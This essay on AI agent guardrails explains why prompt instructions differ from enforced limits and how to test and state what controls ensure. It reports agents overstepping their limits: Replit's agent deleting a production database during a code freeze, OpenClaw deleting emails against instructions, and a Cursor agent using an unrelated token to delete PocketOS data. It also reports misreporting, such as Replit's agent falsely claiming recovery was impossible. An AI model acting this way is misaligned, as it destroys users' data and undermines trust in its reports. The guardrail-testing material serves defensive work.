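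| Who decided | People | Requests per person | Out-of-scope requests approved | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model first, then the person | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The people who set up their own protection were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope requests they saw. Yet they felt no less in control than the other groups.

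Selection could explain part of the difference in approvals, since anyone who firmly objected to an action could have chosen "never" and wouldn't have seen the request. But selection can't explain the last column, which includes everything the rules blocked automatically. The number of requests can't explain it either, because the second group saw about as many.

Yan's experiment is consistent with the idea that setting rules reassures people, but doesn't prove it. The three designs differed in several ways, and nobody measured how carefully participants read. After correction for multiple comparisons, the third group's blocking rate was statistically significantly lower than the first group's but not the second's. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group alone, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The participants had no real money or messages to lose. The retailer's employees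 approve real payments, which should make them more careful, but they do it all day, which gives them more chances to stop reading.

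## Reports of incidents

People who misread a protection may not find out until something gets past it. This happened in several accidents in 2025 and 2026, and people involved in some of them published detailed accounts.

### A code freeze and a request to wait

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building software with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It still deleted the production database, which held the live data. It then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work".

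Lemkin's "code freeze" was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still change the production database. The term suggests that changes are blocked, so this incident is an example of assuming that a protection does everything its name suggests.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the agent had deleted the data and wrote that this "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent can't change live code (Fortune, 2025). The separation probably matters most, because an agent with no access to the production database can't delete it, even if it ignores every instruction.

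In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Yue added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but on Yue's real inbox it started deleting emails without asking. Yue sent it messages from a phone telling it to stop. It carried on until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down.

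A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier text with a shorter version, a step called context compaction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue's instruction got lost in this step. Yue had assumed this control was still active. The weeks of testing couldn't have revealed the problem if the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Goldman (2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". It isn't clear what, if anything, OpenClaw's makers changed afterwards.

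### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the sequence as PocketOS's founder saw it:

1. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. It ran into a mismatch between credentials and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
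2. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token for adding and removing web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion command through the API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway's software obeyed without asking for confirmation.
4. The volume turned out to hold the production database. Its backups disappeared with it.

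The deletion took nine seconds. On paper, PocketOS had several protections against it.

| Protection | What it appeared to ensure | What it ensured |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules from Cursor and PocketOS | No destructive action unless the user asks | Nothing by itself, since the model could act against the rules |
| Staging environment | Mistakes stay out of production | No barrier to a token that also worked in production |
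| Token for managing domains | Access to domains only | Access to the whole account |
| Railway's 48-hour undo | Time to reverse a deletion | Undo in Railway's dashboard, but not through the API |
| Volume backups | A copy outlives the original | A copy that became unavailable along with the original |

This incident shows the mistake of judging guardrails by the number of layers. Crane writes that Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own rules "failed simultaneously". That is unsurprising, because both were text for the same model to read. Once the agent had sent the command, none of the other layers blocked it.

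Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted and that each is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because most of the restrictions Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, whereas Crane also wanted to limit which operations it can perform. A token for one production project might still have been able to delete that project's data.

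They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they were gone and restored the business from a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. Railway later recovered the data.

Railway has since changed the API so that every deletion, including deletion of backups, takes effect only after 48 hours. This is an enforced limit, because it applies to any program that sends the command. Abdelwahab also promotes a newer way to connect AI tools to Railway that offers only a fixed set of operations, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That overstates the protection, because an agent limited to those operations can still use one at the wrong time, as the retailer's refund agent does when it pays $45 that nobody is owed.

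### Why an instruction is only a request

In all three accidents, the agent had instructions that should have stopped it. But an instruction in a prompt only makes an action less likely, and the software that carries out the action never checks the instruction. An enforced limit applies when the software carries out the action, and it gives the same result whatever the model has read.

The accidents show that an instruction can fail in several ways without an attacker. It can drop out of the text that the model reads, as Yue's did. The model can also act against an instruction it still has, as Lemkin's agent apparently did.

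An instruction may also fail to cover the case. One of the rules that Crane's agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Deleting a volume at a hosting company isn't a git command, so software that strictly enforced this rule would still have allowed the deletion.

Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were also requests, which it could fail to follow. Shutting it down at the computer imposed a limit, because a program that isn't running can't delete anything.

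OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, also advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It says critical controls, such as checks on who may do what, must run outside the model in a "deterministic, auditable manner". Where tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with only the access its task requires. Under that advice, an agent working in PocketOS's staging environment could not have obtained a token that worked in production.

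OWASP's main worry is prompt injection, but the accidents strengthen its case because these instructions failed when nobody was trying to defeat them. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the latest edition's advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

If the retailer's ban on refunding final-sale items appears only in the system prompt, the agent can still break it. The ban is enforced if the refund tool looks up the order and refuses when the item was sold as final. The instruction should stay in the prompt as well, because it makes the agent less likely to promise a customer a refund that the tool will reject.

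### Enforced controls that did not run

Moving a control out of the prompt doesn't ensure that it runs. Anthropic has classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap the company disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access.

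The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off blocking, leaving the installed classifiers inactive on this traffic, and also turned off the logging that could have revealed the gap. Anthropic had built the control itself, yet apparently took eleven months to correct it.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from exercises in which testers deliberately seek harmful answers. These numbers are small for 133 million exchanges, but they depend on another LLM judge and exclude anything it missed.

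A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot affected a deterministic control. Companies can label emails as confidential and set data loss prevention rules to keep Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant, from processing them. In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarizing such emails anyway. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a notice in which Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem to have been unaffected, so a company that tested the rule on an inbox email would probably have seen it work.

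Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide and stressed that nobody had seen information they weren't already authorized to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). That may well be true, but the rule was supposed to keep Copilot from processing the emails at all.

Some companies may never have had the protection they expected from a "confidential" label. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* quotes Microsoft documentation stating that labeled material is excluded from Copilot in certain Office apps but remains available to it elsewhere, including in Copilot Chat. A company that relied on the label and set no further rule would have misunderstood it even without the bug.

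### What incident reports cannot show

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it isn't a neutral source. Calculating a rate from its count would also require knowing how many agents ran without trouble.

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, left some test environments connected to the internet because of a configuration error, and models reached real systems outside the test. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic later added a fourth. All four came from tests by the same outside partner.

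The low rate is a poor measure of how reliable the isolation was, because it counts only the runs in which a model reached somebody else's system. A single configuration error may have left thousands of runs open to the internet, most of which did no harm. An engineer who wants to know how often a protection is missing has to count every run in which a model could have reached such a system, and incident reports don't include that number.

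Incident reports also omit the disasters that protections prevent. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach. The public knows about this successful protection only because Claude had already deleted the files.

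The same problem affects large collections of incident reports. For the 2026 edition of its top ten list, OWASP compared a vote among practitioners with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped off the list based on the incident data alone. OWASP attributes the difference to a "defense effect", in which strong defenses keep successful attacks out of the record. Invicti concludes that the low count means the defenses are working. That may be right, but the count would also be low if many injections succeeded without anyone noticing or reporting them.

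Accounts of a single incident can also change as people retell them. TechBriefly reported that Yue's agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman reported that it deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), created almost four months later, states only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

The agents' own explanations make the incidents seem better understood than the evidence supports. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Crane's listed the principles it had violated, which Crane calls a confession. A model asked why it did something will write a plausible answer, whether or not it describes the cause. The list is reasonable evidence of which rules Crane's agent had received, but it doesn't reliably explain why the agent broke them. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored.

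The timing of a report also matters. Crane published his account of the PocketOS deletion about 30 hours after it happened, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Anyone who read only that post would think three months of bookings were permanently lost.

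## Writing down and testing what a control ensures

One harmless request would have shown that PocketOS's token for managing domains could also control the rest of its account. But an engineer has little reason to send such a request unless somebody has written down the claim that the token works only for domains. The six parts of a guarantee are enough to write a statement that a test can check.

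### A claim that a test can contradict

Suppose the retailer's engineers describe the refund agent as "protected against prompt injection". It is hard to think of a test result that would prove them wrong. If an attack gets through, they can reply that no protection is perfect, or that they meant a different kind of attack. They would find this claim harder to wriggle out of:

> Version 3 of the input filter reads every message a customer types into the chat window, and the agent starts only after the filter has finished. In November's test, the filter missed 100 of 1,000 messages written to obtain refunds that nobody owed. It doesn't read receipts or order notes. If the filter breaks, the chat window stops accepting messages.

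The second version is less flattering, but a colleague can check every sentence of it. For example, a single message that reaches the agent while the filter is down would disprove its last sentence.

Small differences in wording matter in exact rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example of a refund tool with the requirement "Refunds are limited to $500 or less". The rule printed below it permits only amounts under 500, so it doesn't permit a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. The mistake is minor but easy to make, and one test at exactly $500 would catch it.

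The table gives a statement for each of the retailer's four layers. The test results are invented. The engineers have already changed the defaults that would have let traffic through.

| Part | Input filter | LLM judge | Limit in code | Employee approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Fewer messages written to obtain an unowed refund reach the agent | Fewer unowed refunds reach the payment service | No single refund of $500 or more | No refund above $50 without an employee's approval |
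| Coverage | Text typed into the chat window | Every call to the refund tool | Every call to the refund tool | Calls to the refund tool above $50 |
| Conditions | The agent waits for the verdict | The delivery record is correct and reaches the judge | The rule is active, and only this tool can pay out money | The screen shows the true amount and the delivery record |
| Strength | Missed 100 of 1,000 test messages | Missed 100 of 1,000 test refunds | Always | Waiting for approval: always. Spotting an unowed refund: not measured |
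| Response | Blocks the message | Blocks the refund | Refuses the call | Holds the payment until someone decides |
| Breakdown | Chat window closes | Refund waits | Refund fails | Refund waits |

The last column has two entries for strength because software can always hold a payment until someone clicks "approve", but that person may not notice a bad refund. The second entry is "not measured", which is better than a guess. The retailer could measure how often the person notices by adding refunds it knows to be improper to the approval queue, with payment switched off.

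The stack needs its own statement:

1. Property: the retailer pays fewer refunds that nobody owes, and no single refund of $500 or more.
2. Coverage: every call to the refund tool. The filter helps only if the customer typed the misleading text, and the employee only if the refund is above $50.
3. Conditions: those of all four layers. Also, no layer changes text that another layer needs.
4. Strength: for refunds of up to $50 requested in the chat window, 46 of 1,000 improper test requests got past both the filter and the judge. Nobody has measured the rate for misleading text in receipts, where the judge works alone. There is no limit on the total of many small refunds.
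5. Response: any layer can stop a refund by itself.
6. Breakdown: if the filter breaks, the chat window closes. If another layer breaks, refunds stop but the agent still answers questions.

### Checking that the layers fit together

Engineers who combine components from different teams can use contract-based design to find gaps between the parts. Each component gets a contract containing an assumption about what its surroundings will supply and a guarantee of what it will do in return. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies the method to AI agents. In one of its examples, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization information and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

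A component meets its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does, so if the assumption is false, the component meets its contract whatever it does. The retailer's judge could rely on a faulty delivery record and approve a thousand false claims without breaking its contract. Software by Xiao and colleagues therefore tracks assumptions and guarantees separately, and blocks any action that would irreparably violate either.

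In the architecture that Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose for agents, each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. The retailer's stack doesn't fit together so neatly:

- The judge assumes that the text it reads isn't manipulating it. The filter ensures this for some typed messages, but not for receipts.
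- The judge also assumes that the delivery record is correct, which no guardrail ensures.
- The limit in code assumes that money can leave only through the refund tool. This is false if the agent can also grant store credit.
- The $50 approval threshold assumes that small refunds stay small in total, but no earlier layer adds them up.

An engineer can find all four gaps on paper in an afternoon, but testing each layer separately might reveal none of them. The last gap is probably the easiest to fix. A rule in code could replace the false assumption behind it by adding up each customer's refunds and stopping them at $500 a month.

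Some assumptions will remain, and somebody has to be responsible for them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes that responsibility part of the agreement. In its example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family on a budget of €2,000. Before each tool call, the agent has to supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the contract, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. Every proof has to take earlier spending into account, so the family can set one total budget without limiting each payment separately.

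Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one. The proof assumes that the proof checker and the Airlock's software work correctly and that the tool descriptions are accurate. The parties record each remaining assumption and who has agreed to be responsible for it. One constraint in the travel contract requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10 by a language model that both parties chose beforehand. The contract ensures that the model gave each hotel that rating, but not that the family will like the hotel.

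The retailer could name who is responsible for each of its own conditions without any mathematics. A warehouse manager could be responsible for the delivery records, and the payments team for the claim that only one tool can pay out money.

When several conditions must all hold, their failure rates add up. Bensalem and colleagues give a lower limit for three guarantees that hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The probability that all three hold is at least

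p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each holds 99% of the time, all three hold at least 97% of the time, however their failures are correlated. Assuming independence would give 97.03%, so correlation matters much less here than it does for the joint miss rate of two filters. (A second formula in the same paper adds back the rates at which pairs of guarantees fail together. It isn't a safe lower limit. If all three guarantees failed on the same 1% of cases, the formula would give 100% when the true figure is 99%.)

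### The tests, in order

The cheapest tests come first, because a measured miss rate means nothing if the control isn't running.

**Does it run on every path?** The engineers list every way to reach the refund tool, such as the chat window, a handoff from another agent and the overnight job. They replace the control with a stub that always refuses, then try a refund by each route. AWS advertises "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees" for agent actions that go through its gateway, so an engineer who uses it should look for routes that avoid the gateway. OpenAI's Agents SDK runs input guardrails only for the first agent, so an engineer who uses one should send one message straight to the refund agent and another through the reception agent.

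**Does it react to a harmless known case?** For decades, a standard test of this kind for antivirus software has been the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs treat as a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* explains that it lets people test their software without risking the damage a real virus could do. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) describes the file as a way to check that security software "has been installed and is active". A program that detects the file may still miss most real viruses.

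AI developers have few equivalents. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* included a string that developers could send to test how their application handled a refusal. The page no longer listed the string in November 2026, so developers may be better off writing their own test cases. The retailer could use a test customer to request refunds of $499.99, $500 and $500.01. To test the judge, it could request a refund on an order that doesn't exist.

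The engineers also have to look for the result in the right place. Anthropic warns that a refusal by its streaming classifiers arrives as a successful response, so a dashboard that counts only errors won't count it. AWS's *Test your guardrail* describes a trace that developers can turn on in Bedrock to see what a guardrail blocked and why.

**What happens when it breaks?** The engineers mistype the judge's model name, cut its network connection, and make it return an empty or garbled reply. After each change, they request a refund and check whether it goes through. In OpenAI Guardrails, this test should fail under the default settings and pass once `raise_guardrail_errors` is true. OpenAI notes that this setting covers only guardrails that fail to run, not violations that a working guardrail detects, so the known case needs its own test.

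**Does it act in time?** When a guardrail and a payment run at the same time, either can finish first, so one good result proves little. Engineers can settle the question by delaying the guardrail's answer by ten seconds. If the test payment service receives an order during the delay, the guardrail doesn't prevent payments, however fast it usually is. The same test works for approvals, which OpenAI recommends before an agent takes an action with side effects. Blocking the result of a tool call doesn't undo what the tool has already done, as Xiao and colleagues point out, so it can't replace blocking the call.

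To test whether the assembled stack works, the engineers send a mix of proper and improper requests through the complete system. They should count an improper request as stopped only if no payment order reaches the test payment service, because a log can show that a refund was rejected even though the retailer paid it. The proper requests show whether the layers block honest customers or interfere with one another.

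**Which layers missed each case?** In normal operation, the judge never sees requests that the filter has blocked, so the logs can't show how often both would miss the same request. The engineers therefore also run each layer separately on every case and record the results in a table with one row per case and one column per layer. They can then calculate joint miss rates as Yang did, with "review" as a separate verdict.

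**Does the control still work after a change?** Xiao and colleagues show how much a new model can change the results. They tested agents in seven fields on customer-service tasks that the rules permitted and others that the rules forbade. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Where the rules were | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 91% | 32% |
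| In the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| With a second model that judged each call | 24% | 98% |
| In contracts that ordinary code checked | 90% | 98% |

When the researchers switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, while the code stayed at 98%. A team that had tested the prompt once and then changed models to save money would have lost about half its protection. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and their software was developed from the company's own. They also built the contracts from the benchmark's published rules, so the result shows that code can enforce stated rules, but not whether those rules were right.

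The engineers should also test again when a prompt, a tool or a filter's version changes. Some makers update hosted filters without asking their customers, so the engineers should repeat the tests on a schedule as well.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose the retailer sends 300 improper refund requests through the stack and none gets a payment. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

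(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean trials the limit is 0.99%, which supports the claim "below 1%". If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 clean trials in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Thirty clean trials support only "below 10%", and supporting "below 0.1%" takes about 3,000.

The same formula helps researchers plan small medical trials. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive the drug with an added treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the new rate is below 31%. That is enough to justify a larger trial, but Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such limited data that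 a treatment is harmless.

A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the retailer would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further miss, to claim "below 1%". For the filter and judge together, 46 misses in 1,000 trials give a limit of about 6%.

The retailer can easily misapply this rule by counting the wrong trials. Only improper requests count toward a miss rate, so testing 300 ordinary customer messages provides almost no evidence about it. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) makes the same point about limits on an agent's tool calls. The rate of successful attacks across all traffic equals the share of traffic under attack multiplied by the success rate of those attacks. If 1 in 1,000 refund requests is improper, the retailer could remove every guardrail and still truthfully claim that fewer than 1% of requests end in an improper payment.

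The trials also have to differ from one another and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one false story about a lost parcel are closer to one trial than to 300. The engineers should test with cases other than the ones they used to write the rules. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded prompt-injection attacks against two sets of contracts. The attacks succeeded 5.3% of the time against contracts written without knowledge of them and 1.7% of the time against contracts derived from them. The researchers treat the lower figure only as a diagnostic.

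Finally, someone has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a study's report that there was none. If the retailer counts a miss only when a customer complains, it will have a long run of trials with no recorded misses, because people who receive money they aren't owed seldom complain.

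None of this covers an attacker who adapts. The formula assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the trials, but an attacker chooses the cases. Suppose a filter misses 1% of the messages an attacker might send. The attacker can keep trying until one gets through, which takes about 100 attempts on average, and then reuse whatever worked. From then on, the filter's miss rate on that attacker's messages could be close to 100%, even though the engineers' test was sound. The statement should therefore give a miss rate for a specified mix of cases and, separately, how long a specified attacker took to get through.

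### Certified miss rates

The 3/n rule applies to a guardrail that the developer chose before the test. In practice, developers try several versions and keep the best, and the best of 20 versions probably owes part of its score to luck. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this luck when choosing an LLM judge's instructions. Its method looks for instructions that let through as many harmless cases as possible while keeping the miss rate below a limit that the developer sets.

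Their simpler method works in five steps:

1. Divide the labeled examples at random. A fifth are for writing instructions, three fifths for certification and a fifth for a final test.
2. Have a language model write 20 versions of the instructions, using only the first group.
3. Run each version on the attacks in the certification group and calculate an upper limit on its miss rate. To allow for a 10% risk of error across all 20 versions, give each one a risk of only 0.5%.
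4. Discard every version whose upper limit is above the target.
5. Of the remaining versions, choose the one that passes the most harmless cases. If none remains, certify nothing.

The third step is demanding when there is little data. One of their collections has only 149 attacks for certification. To be certified as having a miss rate below 10%, a version could miss at most 5 of them, or 3.4%. No version met this limit with either of the two judges tested.

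A second method repeatedly rewrites the instructions using the certification results. This would normally invalidate the statistics, because the instructions would gradually come to fit the certification examples. The method avoids this by limiting the information the search gets from those examples. If they agree with an estimate from the training examples, the search receives only that estimate. Otherwise it receives a rounded figure, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

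Jawad and colleagues prove that, with at least 90% probability, the chosen instructions have a true miss rate no higher than the target. The proof assumes that future cases come from the same source as the certification examples. In the experiments, every certified version stayed within its target on the final test. The simpler method certified instructions in 8 of 12 prompt-injection settings, and the second method did so in all 12. When the researchers divided one collection in 50 ways with a target of 20%, the second method certified instructions 49 times, and all 49 met the target.

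The table shows what certification cost in false alarms. It gives the second method's results for GPT-5.4-mini on prompt injections hidden in outside material.

| Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None (original instructions) | 38% | 7% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% |
| 10% | 1% | 22% |

These are loose limits for a guardrail that protects money, and the strictest one blocks more than a fifth of harmless material. The certificate makes this tradeoff visible, but it doesn't improve the judge. If a system is wrong too often, there may be nothing to certify. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a related method certified nothing on a set of questions with an 80% error rate, even with a target as loose as 20%.

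The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who can try again. Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts separately, allowing up to 100 at each of 30 attacks. Instructions from two ordinary optimization tools eventually let through about 80% of the attacks, while those certified for a 10% target let through at most 7%. That is encouraging, but 7% is only two of the 30 attacks, and the 95% upper limit is nearly 20%. The attempts also came from a prepared list and didn't adapt to the judge's answers.

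A certified judge still needs the break-it test. In these experiments, the software treated any reply it couldn't read as "allow". Unreadable replies to attacks count as misses, so the certificate accounts for them, but only for as many as occurred during certification, and an outage that made every reply unreadable would let everything through.

### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

All of these methods need examples with known answers, but some companies can't label their real traffic because privacy rules prevent anyone from reading it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) partly solves this problem with a second model that estimates whether each of a guardrail's verdicts is correct. The second model receives the input and the verdict, but was trained only on labeled examples gathered elsewhere.

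The researchers tested the idea on 13 datasets and three guardrails, each time holding out one dataset to stand in for unfamiliar traffic. Granite Guardian's verdicts were correct 58% of the time, and the best second model correctly judged whether a verdict was right 84% of the time. For Qwen3Guard, a stronger guardrail, the figures were 68% and 79%, and there were only 6 of the 13 datasets on which the second model did better than simply trusting the guardrail.

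CorrectGuard does not prove a limit on any miss rate. Some of the second models give a probability that a verdict is correct, but even the best was off by about 21 percentage points on average. The probabilities are more useful for ranking verdicts. With the best ranking for each guardrail, Faulkner and colleagues could accept 24% to 36% of its verdicts with at most 10% of those wrong. They found the cutoffs for acceptance using the correct answers, which a company that can't read its traffic doesn't have.

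The retailer therefore couldn't use CorrectGuard to fill in the "strength" entry for its judge. It could use the ranking to choose which small refunds an employee should see, but that would change the "response" entry. Faulkner and colleagues similarly recommend having a stronger automated evaluator recheck the least trustworthy verdicts.

### Cost, shifting traffic and stale statements

At five minutes each, an employee would need 25 hours to write and label 300 improper requests, and supporting a claim of "below 0.1%" would take ten times as long. Formal proofs take even more time, and Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that writing a precise contract is itself a substantial task. They suggest reusing reviewed templates for common operations such as payments.

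But cheaper tests are often more useful than the most expensive ones. The retailer can check its $500 limit with a few amounts near the boundary on each path, because a deterministic rule doesn't need 300 trials of the same kind. The tests for paths, breakdowns and timing take perhaps a day and can reveal faults that let everything through. I would run them before paying for a more precise estimate of the judge's miss rate.

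Checks can also slow the application. Bensalem and colleagues limit their proposal to agents that plan slowly enough to leave time for the checks. The delay depends on the kind of check. In the customer-service tests by Xiao and colleagues, checking the contracts in code added 0.135 seconds to a typical task, and a second model added 1.34 seconds.

Shifting traffic is a harder problem, because a certificate based on last spring's attacks may no longer hold in the fall, as Jawad and colleagues acknowledge. If only the mix of attacks has changed, the retailer can recalculate its average miss rate from separate rates for each kind of attack, but those rates don't help with a new kind. Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually as conditions drift from those assumed, but they concede that the necessary methods don't yet exist for language models. For now, the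 retailer has to keep collecting recent cases and testing on them. It should also rely on enforced limits for losses it can't afford, because a limit like the $500 rule works the same way on unforeseen traffic.

Written statements also become outdated, and an old one may be more dangerous than none because it looks authoritative. Developers should treat the statement as part of the software. It should include the date and the versions tested, and the release process should block a new version until the tests have run again. Much of the text can stay the same when a model changes. Bensalem and colleagues note that the structure of their contracts carries over, but the probabilities have to come from new data. If the retailer changes its judge's model, the entry for strength should go back to "not measured" until the retailer repeats the test.

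## Telling others what a control ensures

The retailer's engineers can use a six-part statement because they know the system. The retailer's customers, its bank and perhaps a regulator also want to know what the controls do, but most of them won't read a table about what happens when the controls break down.

### What Microsoft promises to fix

Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, public since 2018, lists the protections the company intends to repair when someone finds a way around them. Microsoft (2018) said it wanted researchers and customers to know which reported flaws would lead to a security update.

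If a reported flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or a security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, it normally leaves the matter for a future version of Windows.

A security boundary separates code and data with different levels of trust. For example, one user of a computer can't read another's files without authorization. Microsoft names ten boundaries and makes the same promise for some features, such as BitLocker disk encryption.

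Microsoft makes no such promise for defense-in-depth features. One is User Account Control, the prompt that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes. By default, Microsoft won't issue a fix if someone finds a way around the prompt, even though the feature's stated goal of preventing unwanted changes without an administrator's consent sounds like a boundary. Microsoft reasons that an attacker who gets past a defense-in-depth feature still needs another flaw, or a trick such as deceiving the user, to do harm.

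Microsoft also lists components "commonly mistaken as boundaries", including Windows Server Containers. These keep applications apart on one machine, but the applications share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and customers can't tell that from the word "container". A company that runs programs for customers who might attack each other should use Hyper-V Isolated Containers instead. Microsoft added the warning in January 2019, four months after it first published the criteria. Customers should assume that a component isn't a boundary unless Microsoft names it as one.

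The retailer could sort its own layers this way. The limit in code is a boundary, so even one $500 refund that goes through is a flaw the engineers commit to fixing. The filter and the judge are defense in depth and are expected to miss some requests, so a single miss isn't a flaw. Employee approval is partly a boundary and partly defense in depth. It is a flaw if a payment goes out without an employee clicking to approve it, but not if an employee approves a bad refund.

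Microsoft's reason for not fixing defense-in-depth features applies less well to the retailer, though, because it depends on a boundary that still protects the system when the feature fails. When the judge misses a $45 refund, no other control catches it.

### Which guardrail failures AI makers count

AI makers now make a similar distinction, but they mostly sort failures by the resulting harm rather than by the component that failed. In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act on that user's behalf, without any action by the victim. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to important. Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, which fits OWASP's advice not to treat the prompt as a secret.

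The other large makers publish where they draw the line through bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems in March. Google announced its program in October 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Anthropic limits its main program to its infrastructure and code. All of them handle jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, separately.

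| Maker | Counts | Excluded or handled separately |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Prompt injection that exposes another user's data or acts for that user | Harmful content, which gets no severity rating |
| OpenAI | Prompt injection that hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks |
| Google, according to SecurityWeek | Attacks that change a victim's account or leak data | Prompt injections and jailbreaks as such |
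| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |

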